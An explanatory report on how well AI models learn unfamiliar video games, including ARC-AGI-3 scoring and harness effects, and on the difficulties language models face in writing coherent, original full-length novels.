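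In 2015 Lehman and Miikkulainen suggested replacing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, with a varied set of unannounced video games. The program would receive the same information as a human player. *AI Researchers, Video Games Are Your Friends!* (2016) explains that secrecy matters because developers who know which games are coming can adjust the whole system to suit them, even if they never train it on those games directly. *Language and Thought* (2025) likewise treats learning almost any video game at human speed as a good sign of general reasoning, and says that no system could yet do this.

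### Why existing methods might fall short

Reinforcement learning agents need far more practice than people do, and even after training, changing the colours on the screen or moving objects can ruin their play. Popular Science gives the example of a curiosity-driven agent that may need four million key presses, or 37 hours of continuous play, to finish a game. People usually work out even completely new mechanics in under ten hours. The agent takes only about four times as long as a person, but it presses a key 30 times a second. OpenAI Five, which played the equivalent of 45,000 years of Dota 2, is a clearer example of how much practice these agents can need.

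Planning programs, such as those for chess and Go, need less practice because they simulate moves before choosing one. But this requires a fast, accurate simulation, which most modern video games cannot provide.

Language models learned mainly from text, not from long sequences of situations and actions. Togelius and colleagues think these models also lack a way to accumulate and refine knowledge over many hours of play. They write that a model facing a game it has not seen will meet with "almost certain failure". When models do succeed, it is often largely because someone built a harness for that one game, as with the ready-made manoeuvres in many StarCraft tests. Togelius and colleagues don't accept programming as a counterexample, because they regard it as a kind of game with clear rules and quick feedback, on which models have trained very heavily.

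Tests from 2025 supported this view. In *Measuring General Intelligence* (2025), GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet played newly generated games against opponents trained with reinforcement learning and won only 7.5% to 9% of them. *GVGAI-LLM* (2025) had language models play more than a hundred games through text and found that the models followed the rules inconsistently. After updating an older game benchmark for language models, Togelius described their performance in NYU Tandon's *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?*: "They fail. They absolutely suck. All of them."

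But DeepSeek-R1 and o1, early reasoning models that work through a problem at length before answering, already won 31% to 36% of the generated games. If one change in how models worked produced that much improvement, failures in 2025 were a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

### Pokémon

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, published predictions for the year on the blog Planned Obsolescence. She thought it about 80% likely that by the end of the year an AI would play Pokémon, or a similarly difficult game, at least as well as a typical ten-year-old. She specified that the model must have no special training for the game, and that its harness must give no more help than the one in Claude Plays Pokémon, a public project in which Anthropic's models play the game.

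In Planned Obsolescence (August 2026), Cotra called this prediction "falsified" because AI had already reached the milestone. Claude Opus 4.7 had finished Pokémon Red in May, after about 112,000 steps over several months. In June, Claude Fable 5 finished FireRed in about 50 hours, which Cotra thought was not far from what a ten-year-old would need. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol has also beaten FireRed.

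Pokémon suits a slow but persistent player. The player explores towns and caves, collects creatures and trains them for turn-based battles. The game waits for the next command, so thinking for a minute does no harm. The hard parts are finding the way and keeping track of a plan over thousands of decisions.

The early Claude Plays Pokémon harness sent the model screenshots and some facts from the game's memory, such as the player's location. The model could press buttons or choose a spot on the screen to walk to, and ordinary code would find the route. It also kept a file of notes, because the game produces far more text than a model can work with at once. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, a post from the developers of an open-source harness, says Fable 5's harness for FireRed also used screenshots.

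These runs show that a general model can pursue a goal over tens of hours, but they are weak evidence that it can learn an unfamiliar game. Pokémon Red dates from 1996, and FireRed is a 2004 remake with largely the same story and map. Fans have written many guides to both, and a model trained on a large part of the internet was probably trained on many of them. It may have learned the order of the gyms and how to beat their leaders before it starts playing. Cotra's Pokémon forecast did not rule out such prior knowledge.

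Cotra is mainly interested in games as a test of in-context learning, which means improving during use without any change to the model's internal numbers. She thinks the fairest way to compare a person with a model is by how much computation each needs to reach the same standard. She estimates that a child's brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second and that a frontier model uses perhaps 4 × 10¹¹ for each token, a word or fragment of a word. On those figures, 50 hours of a child's play takes 1.8 × 10²⁰ operations, enough for a model to process 450 million tokens. She concludes that Claude learned the game much more efficiently than a child would. The comparison leaves out both the training that gave the model its knowledge and the child's first ten years. Estimates of the brain's computing power also differ by factors of a thousand or more, so the result is very uncertain.

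### Slay the Spire

Cotra's harder milestone was for an AI to match a top player at Slay the Spire 2, which had not yet come out in January. She gave this a 20% chance. In this card game, the player climbs a tower and adds cards to a deck along the way, and a single lost fight ends the run. The model had to use a general harness and must not have trained on guides to the game, though it could have time to learn by playing. In August she described the standard as that of a top player after 50 hours with the game.

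By then, agents from a project called Agentic STS had won 6 of 10 runs at the lowest difficulty, Ascension 0, and none of 21 at Ascension 2. With so few runs, the true win rate at Ascension 2 could be as high as 16%, but Cotra judged the results well below what a top player would achieve. The project's developers had also highly optimised its harness for this game, so the results did not meet her conditions. She noted that the research group Epoch AI had done better at the first Slay the Spire, but as far as she knew, its results were still far below top human level. The first game also has much more published advice for a model to memorise.

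Cotra therefore counted the harder milestone as not yet reached. She suspected that the agents had practiced for less than the 50 hours she had in mind, and that more practice would have helped, though probably not enough for them to match top players.

### Games without instructions

When a model finishes a well-documented game, it is unclear how much it already knew about the game. In *Measuring AGI*, Kamradt (2025) raised this problem about Pokémon and proposed testing machines on games that nobody had seen before. He is president of the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that makes tests of general intelligence. In March 2026, the foundation released games of this kind as the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark.

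*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the benchmark, describes 135 small puzzle games that the foundation created in its own studio. Each game is a 64 by 64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. The player can use some combination of five keys, an undo button and a click on any cell. The model is told only that it is playing a game and should try to win. It has to discover what the keys do, which objects matter and what counts as winning.

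The first level of each game is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine the rules in harder ways. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so general knowledge helps little. To check that two games were really different, the developers tested whether one program could solve both and still be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions. They also required that random play solve a level no more than once in 10,000 tries.

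Twenty-five of the games are public. ARC Prize keeps 55 hidden for its own tests of commercial models and another 55 hidden for a competition. The hidden games are harder and share few rules with the public ones.

ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games. It had ten members of the public try each game and kept only the games that at least two finished on their first attempt, so the figure does not mean that a typical person can finish every game. The median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes.

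### How the score works

ARC-AGI-3 scores a model by how few actions it needs. Suppose a middling player among the people who finished level l needed hₗ actions, and the model needed aₗ. The model's score for the level is

Sₗ = (hₗ / aₗ)²,

or zero if it does not finish. Only moves in the game count as actions, so the model can think for as long as it likes between them. A model can earn slightly more than full marks for beating the human player, but the scoring caps this bonus.

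Later levels count for more. In a game with n levels, the score is the average

E = (1·S₁ + 2·S₂ + … + n·Sₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + n).

The table applies this to an invented game with five levels, in which the model finishes only three.

| Level | Human actions | Model's actions | Level score | Weight | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 25% | 2 | 0.50 |
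| 3 | 30 | 60 | 25% | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 40 | Not finished | 0% | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 50 | Not finished | 0% | 5 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 2.25 and the weights to 15, so the model scores 15% for the game. Its benchmark score is the average of its scores over all games. If it had finished all five levels with twice the human number of actions, it would have scored 25%.

A model could therefore score 25% by finishing every game inefficiently, or by finishing a few very well and failing the rest, so the score is not the share of games solved. Squaring the ratio is meant to penalise a model that tries everything until something works. ARC Prize also stops a model that has used five times the usual human number of actions, so a model that would eventually finish a game may receive no credit for it.

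### From 0.5% to 62.7% in six months

The best models scored below 1% at first. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported a top score of 0.37% at launch, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. At that time, ARC Prize compared models with the second-best of ten human players. In April it switched to the middling player described above, and Claude Opus 4.6 led with 0.50%. The table shows how scores rose after that under ARC Prize's standard setup.

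| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March 2026) | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% |

In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, Alberto called GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% scandalously bad by human standards but scandalously good compared with other models. He thought models would master the benchmark by the end of the year if the trend continued.

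The newer models also played differently. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Opus 5 translated puzzles into algebra and worked out equations for reflections. It solved five games that no model had solved before, four of them at or above human level. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* says that Astra described each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand to keep track of them.

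Togelius objects that planning needs a simulation, and a language model can partly meet this objection by writing the game's rules as a program. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach et al. (2026) have a language model write a program that simulates the game, which a conventional planner then uses to search for good moves. They tested this on ten games, including four they had invented for the purpose, and the method matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro playing directly in nine of the ten. *Schema* (2026) applies a similar idea to the public ARC-AGI-3 games, where the agent must first discover the rules by playing. An accurate simulation of a large commercial game would be much harder to write.

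### Why the same model scored 99.9%

ARC Prize also tested GPT-6 Astra with a second harness, the Provider Adapter, and the score rose from 62.7% to 99.9%. The model and the hidden games were the same, but the two harnesses let the model retain different information.

The Standard harness discards a model's private reasoning after every action, so the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write in its replies. The Provider Adapter preserves the reasoning from one turn to the next. When the record grows too long, the adapter uses compaction, which replaces older material with a summary instead of cutting it off.

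Memory seems to have mattered more than reasoning effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points above its score with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. On comparable runs that succeeded in both, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens and was about 3.7 times faster, presumably because the model did not have to repeat earlier reasoning.

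Other models show similar jumps:

| Model | Standard setup | Different harness | Who ran the second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, on one game | 0.0% | 97.1% | ARC Prize, with a harness from Duke University |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | 99.95% | Strands Agents |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | ARC Prize |

These comparisons are not equally reliable. Researchers at Duke looked at three of the public games while developing their harness, which let the model write code to search its record of earlier moves. On another game, Opus 4.6 scored zero with or without the harness, so the improvement did not carry over reliably.

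The 38.3% score for GPT-5.6 Sol comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI said that retained reasoning and compaction had tripled the model's score, but 38.3% is almost five times 7.8%. The two figures probably come from different sets of games, since outsiders can normally test only on the easier public ones. The Strands Agents result is probably from the public games too. ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves, so a high score on them is weak evidence that a model can learn a new game.

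ARC Prize originally refused to use harnesses for official scores, because it wanted to measure the intelligence of the model and not of the people who had prepared it for the test. After OpenAI published its result, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet accepted general settings that any customer can use, provided that developers report the settings and the cost. He still ruled out harnesses that were designed for the benchmark or contained knowledge of its format.

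Astra's 62.7% is the right score to compare with those of earlier models, because all of them played under similar conditions. The 99.9% is a better estimate of how well Astra can learn these games when it can use its normal memory, as human players could use theirs. Many reports compare the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which greatly exaggerates the improvement between the models because the two scores come from different harnesses.

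To score 99.9%, a model has to finish nearly every level about as efficiently as the human player it is compared with. ARC Prize also says Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. That figure must refer to the adapter run, because a model that did this in the Standard harness would have scored far more than 62.7%. The adapter run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while ARC Prize paid its human testers at most about $20 a game.

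Togelius and colleagues were therefore too pessimistic about unfamiliar games of this size. They had also said that language models lack a way to build up knowledge as they play. That was partly because the software around the model was discarding the knowledge. But most people finish or give up on an ARC-AGI-3 game within ten minutes, so the results do not show that a model could keep improving at a complicated new game for tens of hours.

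### Could training on similar puzzles explain the rise?

A company can improve a model's score by training it on many similar puzzles, even if the model never sees the hidden test puzzles. ARC Prize suspects that this happened with its earlier benchmarks, where models had to work out a rule from a few examples of coloured grids. During one test, Gemini 3 correctly identified the number 3 as green without being told which colour went with which number. It had probably seen a lot of ARC material in training.

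Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 had become public. The Decoder points out that the company could have trained the model on similar games, though there is no evidence that it used the hidden ones. Results on a separate benchmark, Witness, give some reason to suspect training on similar games. Witness consists of interactive puzzles that the researcher Guanghan Ning keeps private, and Opus 5 improved far less over Opus 4.8 on them than it had on ARC-AGI-3. In a puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 wrote out the hidden rules before making a move. In another that combined its rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8.

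Ning thinks the pattern fits training on this type of game, but his test cannot show what data Anthropic used. GPT-6 Astra came out even later, so the same doubt applies to its score. ARC Prize's hidden games limit the problem because their rules differ from those of the public games, but they have the same grids, controls and general style. A model that has practised on thousands of such puzzles has learned something broader than a single game but much narrower than video games in general.

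*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (November 2026) explains that entrants in ARC Prize's own competition get one graphics processor for nine hours and no internet connection, which excludes the large commercial models. It argues that perception, meaning the step from a grid of numbers to a sense of shapes and space, holds systems back more than planning does. ARC Prize had concluded in the spring that perception was not the obstacle for frontier models, because the right harness could raise Opus 4.6's score on one game from 0% to 97.1%. Both conclusions could be correct if the smaller systems in the competition have more trouble reading the grid.

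### Commercial games from the screen

Most popular games show the player a moving three-dimensional scene rather than a coloured grid, and the player has to respond while it changes. DeepMind's SIMA 2, announced in 2025, is an agent for such games. It builds on the Gemini language model, takes the screen image as input and acts through a virtual keyboard and mouse. Popular Science reports that DeepMind called it a significant step forward, partly because it can play games it did not train on.

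SIMA 2 mainly carries out tasks that a person sets in ordinary language, such as finding or collecting something. Success at these tasks shows that it can connect words to an unfamiliar world and move around in it, but not that it could work out the goal on its own, as ARC-AGI-3 requires, or play a new game to the end. Togelius and colleagues say such models are still far from matching a human player.

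Reading the screen can be a problem even in simple games. *lmgame-Bench* (Hu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tested models on six well-known games with a harness whose perception, memory and reasoning parts the researchers could switch on and off. The project's slides, *Lmgame Bench*, report that models struggled to understand game boards from pictures alone, so the researchers also supplied the positions of objects as text. Super Mario paused while the model chose an action, but a model could still describe the scene correctly, plan to jump over a pipe, and fail to turn the plan into the right move.

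*AI GameStore* (February 2026) is the test closest to Togelius's top-100 proposal. It generated 100 games based on the most popular titles on Steam and Apple's App Store, then tested seven leading vision-language models on short episodes of each. On most of the games, even the best models scored less than 10% of the human average. They did especially badly on games that required learning how the game's world works, remembering what had happened or planning ahead.

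All seven models are older than Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. Newer models may well do much better on these games, as they have on ARC-AGI-3, where the best score was still about half a percent a month after the study. The short episodes also gave the models little chance to improve with practice, which is the ability Togelius's test is meant to measure.

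## What makes a whole novel hard for a language model to write?

Language models can now produce a text as long as a novel, but they have more trouble making it one coherent story. They have to plan across chapters, keep the facts consistent and avoid overused plots and phrasing. Developers also have no automatic score to train them on.

### Reaching 100,000 words

*Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 writing systems on 2,000 prompts, each for a story of 8,000 to 10,000 words. GPT-4o, from 2024, averaged only 1,241 words, while GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, averaged about 9,000. LongWriter-Zero, which its developers trained to write longer texts, exceeded the requested length, averaging 13,393 words.

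Even newer models often miss the target length when they write everything in one go. In *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, Wan and Chen (2026) asked two models for 10,000 words and counted anything within 20% of that as a success. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded on 74% of first attempts and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 21%.

Writing chapter by chapter solves this problem. For a story of 100,000 words, Wan and Chen's program prompted the model for 40 chapters of about 2,500 words each, counted the words in every draft, and sent back any that were too long or too short. The finished stories averaged between 95,000 and 108,000 words. A story written with DeepSeek-V4-Flash cost about $1.32 in model fees.

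### Planning across chapters

A language model writes from beginning to end, so it has to plant a clue in chapter three before it writes the chapter that explains it. Unless the model has already worked out the explanation, it may not find a good one later. *Style over Story* (2025) lists weak long-range plots, thin character development and a lack of suspense among the problems reported in earlier research.

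The usual remedy is to write an outline first and then expand it. Wan and Chen trace this approach back to story generators from 2018 and 2019. Later systems such as Re3 (2022) and DOC (2023) used large language models to expand and revise the outline in several rounds. Wan and Chen's own system, NstAgent, plans a long story in four steps:

1. The model writes a premise of about 300 words that covers the whole story, including the ending.
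2. It expands the premise into a synopsis with the main characters, events and turning points.
3. It divides the synopsis into acts, usually three to six.
4. It divides the acts into chapters and gives each a title, a description and a target length.

The model then writes the chapters in order, with access to the whole outline. NstAgent can't change the outline after this point, whereas a human novelist can rebuild the plot after discovering halfway through that a minor character is more interesting than the hero.

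An outline also leaves out most of a story's small promises, such as a locked drawer that readers expect someone to open. NstAgent therefore keeps a list of these promises and crosses each one off when a chapter fulfils it. About one promise was still open at the end of a 10,000-word story, compared with about nine at the end of a 100,000-word story. Some of these may be deliberate loose ends, or promises that the model fulfilled but didn't cross off.

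Wan and Chen also had another model look for important plot elements that the story had dropped. It found about two per book in the 100,000-word stories by GPT-5.6 Luna. The number was almost the same when Luna worked from a running summary instead of the list. The list helped DeepSeek-V4-Flash a little more. So a model can record that a plot element needs resolving without finding a good place to resolve it.

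### Keeping the facts consistent

Suppose a novel establishes 200 facts, such as a character's age or the distance between two towns. Any two of them could conflict, which gives

200 × 199 / 2 = 19,900 pairs.

A novel with 200 facts has 19,900 pairs of facts. If one pair in 10,000 contains a contradiction, the book will have about two contradictions, and its chance of having none is 0.9999 to the power of 19,900, or about 14%. Doubling the number of facts to 400 roughly quadruples both figures, to 79,800 pairs and about eight contradictions.

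This example is too pessimistic because it treats every pair as equally risky. A character's eye colour, for instance, can't contradict the distance between two towns. Li and colleagues found that errors grew roughly in proportion to length, at least in stories of up to about 10,000 words.

Wan and Chen's results suggest the same for longer texts. If every pair of facts were equally likely to conflict, the last tenth of a 100,000-word novel would contain about 19 times as many contradictions as a complete 10,000-word story, because its facts could also conflict with everything in the first nine-tenths. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash worked from a running summary, the rate rose by only 25%, from 8.5 to 10.6 reported errors per 10,000 words, excluding dropped plot elements. The true increase may be larger, since subtle contradictions are harder to find in a long book. *ConWriter* (2026) likewise notes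 that the error rate need not rise with length if the story stays coherent.

The most common errors in Li and colleagues' study concerned factual details and the order of events. On average, contradictions about geography appeared 31% of the story's length after the fact they contradicted, while slips in the narrator's point of view appeared within 5%. A program can catch a point-of-view slip by checking nearby paragraphs, but to catch a geographical error it must keep track of details from several chapters earlier.

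Li and colleagues also found that two small Qwen models were less certain about the next word in passages that contained errors. Their entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probabilities over possible words, was 12% and 19% higher in those passages than in the text as a whole. A writing program could treat any rise in entropy as a possible warning sign and pause to check its facts.

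### Summaries, story records and revision

A model can reread everything written so far before each new chapter, but this takes a lot of computation, and models can overlook details in very long texts. Many systems therefore use a rolling summary. After each chapter, the model writes a new summary from the old one and the latest chapter, then uses it when writing the next chapter.

Each rewrite can lose details. A detail with a 99% chance of surviving each rewrite has only a 68% chance of surviving the 38 rewrites between the first chapter and the fortieth. The model also has to guess which details will matter. *Narrative World Model* (2026) describes the same weakness and tests memory systems on 176 questions about stories that each require evidence from at least two chapters.

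NstAgent replaces the summary with a structured record that has three parts: the current state of each character, past events that the outline doesn't mention, and promises still to fulfil. It works through each chapter as follows:

1. The model reads the outline and the record. If it needs an exact detail, it can search or reread earlier chapters.
2. It writes the chapter and can correct any mistakes it notices, including mistakes in earlier chapters.
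3. It updates the record by replacing the entries for characters who have changed, adding new events and promises, and removing promises it has kept.

The rest of the record stays unchanged, so details don't drift as they can in a summary. For one story of 110,700 words, the final record covered 17 characters, 153 events and six open promises in 18,500 words, a sixth of the story's length.

Other systems split the work among agents, which are copies of a model with different instructions. In StoryWriter, some agents plan events while others write and criticise the text, and they share a compressed history of the story. DOME stores characters, objects and their relationships in a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts. Maintaining this graph took about 3,500 model calls for one 10,000-word story, compared with 68 for NstAgent.

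The table shows how many contradictions a model judge reported per 10,000 words in Wan and Chen's tests. For the long stories, the judge checked roughly the last 10,000 words for errors but could compare that passage with everything before it.

| Method | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 10,000 words | GPT-5.6 Luna, 10,000 words | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 100,000 words | GPT-5.6 Luna, 100,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
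| Whole story in one call | 9.3 | 8.0 | – | – |
| DOME | 16.8 | 11.4 | – | – |
| StoryWriter | 11.8 | 7.7 | – | – |
| Rolling summary | 9.2 | 6.7 | 11.8 | 9.4 |
| NstAgent | 6.4 | 6.8 | 7.2 | 7.2 |

More elaborate methods did not always help. DOME did worse than asking for the whole story at once, and so did StoryWriter with one of the two models. NstAgent's structured record made no real difference for GPT-5.6 Luna at 10,000 words, where a summary can still hold nearly everything. At 100,000 words, the record reduced reported errors by 23% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 39% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

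Wan and Chen also removed parts of NstAgent to see which ones mattered. At 20,000 words, the full system had 8.4 reported errors per 10,000 words. Without the record it had 9.4, and without the ability to search, reread and correct earlier chapters it had 9.8. Both versions still had fewer errors than the rolling summary, which had 10.9.

Revision is the remaining common method. The system in *Long Story Generation via Knowledge Graph and Literary Theory* (2025) starts with an outline and adds plot twists to it. A simulated writer then expands the outline and revises the text after comments from a simulated reader. If the story is too short, the system extends the outline. Finally, it checks the ending against the original outline and the main characters' goals. *ConWriter* also checks and repairs the story as it writes.

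Revision seems to have contributed little to NstAgent's results. GPT-5.6 Luna corrected an earlier passage only about once in every ten 100,000-word stories, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so about twice per story. The models mostly avoided errors because they had the right facts available as they wrote. Many novelists, by contrast, rewrite whole chapters after finishing a first draft.

### Counting contradictions

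Li and colleagues used OpenAI's o4-mini to look for 19 kinds of error and required it to quote the conflicting passages. GPT-5 had the lowest rate, 0.11 errors per 10,000 words, compared with 0.31 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Taken at face value, GPT-5's rate means that a novel it wrote would contain only about one contradiction.

Wan and Chen adapted the same benchmark and got error rates more than ten times as high. DOME scored 1.0 in Li and colleagues' study and 11.4 to 16.8 in Wan and Chen's. The judge and its instructions probably explain most of the gap. The systems may also have used different writing models, but newer models are unlikely to be ten times worse. In one trial, Wan and Chen nearly tripled the number of errors the judge reported in the same stories just by marking every chapter as one to check. Error rates are therefore useful for comparing methods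 within one study, but not for measuring how many contradictions a novel contains.

To measure how much their checker missed, Li and colleagues planted 1,000 errors in 200 stories. The checker found 55% of them, and 88% of its reports were correct. Two professional web novelists found only 14% or 17% (the paper gives both figures). But each was paid a dollar per story and finished all 200 within two days, which is about five minutes per story if they worked eight-hour days. Their result is therefore weak evidence of what a careful human editor would find.

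Longer books are also harder to judge, because a judge that reads a whole novel reports fewer errors per word as the novel gets longer. When Wan and Chen had complete stories judged, the number of reported contradictions rose from 3.7 at 20,000 words to 9.3 at 100,000, only two and a half times as many in a story five times as long. They therefore limited the judge to the final 10,000 words.

Wan and Chen tested the new arrangement by planting 120 pairs of contradictory statements, some about 100,000 words apart. The judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reported all 120 but put one in the wrong category. A weaker judge had found 93% in shorter stories and only 53% in longer ones. The planted statements were conspicuous, so DeepSeek-V4-Pro may still miss subtler errors. When they inserted 24 pairs of statements that agreed with each other, it wrongly reported a quarter of them as the type of contradiction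 being tested. It also often counted a single error under several headings.

Published novels contain mistakes too, but none of these tests gives a human novel's error rate for comparison. *Finding Flawed Fictions* (Sclar, Tsvetkov and Ahuja, 2025) does compare human and model writing, but in short stories. It uses an automatic method to detect plot holes, which are events that break the logic of a story's own world. The method detected them in model-generated stories at more than twice the rate of the human originals, and in model-written summaries at a rate more than 50% higher than the originals. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the gap may have narrowed.

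### How well do model judges agree with people?

Contradictions are the easiest flaw to check in a novel, because a judge can point to two passages that conflict. The quality of a story is harder to judge because people's tastes differ. The table shows how often automatic judges agreed with people when choosing between two stories, where random choices would agree half the time.

| Study | What the judge had to decide | Agreement with people |
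|---|---|---|
| *LitBench* | Which of two stories from Reddit people preferred | 73% for the best general model; 78% for specially trained judges |
| *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) | Which story was more creative | 68% for a specially trained judge |
| D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* | Which of two stories had a plot closer to a third | 81% for GPT-5; 82% for a method that compares plot summaries numerically |

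In the study of plots, two people agreed with each other 86% of the time, so the automatic methods came close to human performance. Judging quality seems harder. The best general model in *LitBench*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, is from early 2025, so current models may agree with people more often.

An agreement of 73% can hide a real difference between two writing models. Suppose readers prefer model A's story to model B's in 60% of pairs, and the judge's mistakes fall at random. The judge will then choose A in

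0.60 × 0.73 + 0.40 × 0.27 = 55%

of pairs, which is hard to tell from an even split without several hundred comparisons. Random mistakes do average out over enough stories. But if a judge consistently prefers ornate prose, for instance, more comparisons will only make the wrong answer look more certain.

Researchers still rely on such judges because human readers are slow. *WebNovelBench* (2026) uses one to score 24 models on eight aspects of storytelling. Each model turns a synopsis into a story, and the benchmark converts the story's score to a percentile rank among more than 4,000 Chinese web novels written by people. EQ-Bench, a set of public tests for language models, includes one that scores a long story chapter by chapter. The chapter scores can reveal a decline in quality as the story goes on, but a well-written chapter can score highly even if it contradicts a much earlier one.

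The judges also need testing. EQ-Bench's *Emotional Intelligence Benchmark for LLMs* describes a test called Judgemark, in which a model scores stories by 19 other models on 36 narrow criteria. Fiction.liveBench, a benchmark that Epoch AI tracks, has models answer 36 questions about 30 stories in versions of different lengths. It tests reading, which matters for judging because a model that loses track of a long story can't assess its plot.

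In Wan and Chen's study, the judge gave NstAgent's 100,000-word stories about 9.2 out of 10 for writing quality. The rolling-summary stories scored 9.0 to 9.1 despite more contradictions. Scores this close to the maximum leave little room to separate a competent novel from an excellent one, and no people read the stories to check the scores.

### The same story again and again

For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) asked four models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI to write a story, with no further instructions. They collected 20,000 stories, and 88.3% contained at least one of the same 11 words. "Lighthouse" appeared in 51% of the stories and the name Elias in 26%. Claude Haiku 4.5 titled 56% of its stories "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret". Elias was about 900 times as common in the stories as in a collection of 2,700 published novels.

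A model could choose a different name each time and still tell the same story. D K and Hatzel compared plots directly. They took 44 prompts from a Reddit writing forum, along with stories people had written for them, and had ten models write stories from the same prompts. They then took one story as a reference and determined which of two others had a more similar plot.

When a model wrote the reference story, another model's story was nearly always closer to it than a person's. For most models, two stories by the same model matched in 80% to 90% of comparisons. When a person wrote the reference, another person's story was closer only 31% of the time.

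A person's story resembles a machine's more than another person's, as we would expect if models write something like an average story. If human stories were points scattered around the edge of a circle with a radius of 1, the centre would be 1 away from every point, while two random points would be about 1.27 apart on average. A story at the centre would therefore be closer to most human stories than they are to each other, even though it has nothing distinctive about it.

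This also explains how a machine-written story can do well with readers in a blind comparison and still be unoriginal. Someone who reads only one story can't know that the model has written similar ones many times. In an early example, Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes in AI*, gave GPT-4 the opening of a Franz Kafka story in which a lost man asks a policeman for directions. In Kafka's ending, the policeman tells him to give up and turns away. None of GPT-4's 100 attempts ended similarly, and in 50 of them the policeman told the man to take the second left.

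Simple fixes haven't solved the problem. D K and Hatzel showed models all the earlier stories for a prompt and asked for one as different as possible, but the new stories still resembled each other more than they resembled people's. They also raised the temperature, which makes a model choose less likely words more often, but this had little effect on models that had gone through preference training.

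These experiments used very short stories, and a novel's outline gives a person or a program more opportunity to steer the model away from its habits. There is less evidence on novels. In *Creative Convergence or Imitation?* (2026), popular Chinese models continued the same novel openings five times each. All of them developed the plot in very similar ways, often with a hero who sets out, defeats an enemy and triumphs. *Style over Story* also cites evidence that models' prose style is more uniform than people's.

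### How preference training may narrow variety

After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further on people's preferences. People or other models compare two answers, and the training makes answers like the preferred one more likely. A penalty limits how far the model moves from its earlier behaviour, much as AlphaStar's developers penalised it for moving away from human play.

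In the standard version of this method, the ideal result has a simple form. If the model originally wrote story s with probability p(s), and r(s) is the story's reward, the new probability is proportional to

p(s) · exp(r(s) / β),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model writes ten kinds of story equally often, and judges like one kind slightly more, by one point. With β = 1, that kind rises from 10% of the output to 23%. With β = 0.25, it rises to 86%. A mild preference can therefore crowd out nearly everything else, even if judges think the other nine kinds are almost as good.

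The evidence fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. D K and Hatzel tested ten models, including versions of the Allen Institute's OLMo 3 from different stages of training. The version trained only to imitate examples wrote the most varied stories of the ten, and the versions with preference training and reinforcement learning were more repetitive. But even the imitation-only version's stories were closer to those of other models than to people's, so preference training can't be the only cause. D K and Hatzel note that earlier studies disagreed about whether such training makes a model's wording more or less original.

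Hamilton and Mimno searched for the lighthouse stories in OLMo 3's training data. Only 3.8% of the roughly 79,000 stories in the later stages of training contained any of the 11 words. The share was 3.0% in the examples the model learns to imitate, 8.0% in the preference data and 10.9% in the data for reinforcement learning. Many of the other stories contained copyrighted characters or adult content. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that training the model to avoid such material leaves it with a small number of safe stories, but they leave the question open.

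### Training without a checkable reward

Generating enough novels for trial-and-error training might be affordable, since a million would cost about $1.3 million at $1.32 each. Judging them is much harder. A person reading 250 words a minute needs nearly seven hours to finish a 100,000-word novel, so reading a million of them once would take almost seven million hours. Even then, a single verdict on a whole novel would barely indicate which chapter needed to change.

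Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the result. It has helped with length, as in LongWriter-Zero, partly because a program can count words. A developer could also reward a model for avoiding contradictions, but the easiest way for the model to avoid them is to write a vaguer book. In the earlier example, cutting the facts from 200 to 100 reduces the expected contradictions from two to about 0.5, and probably makes the novel duller.

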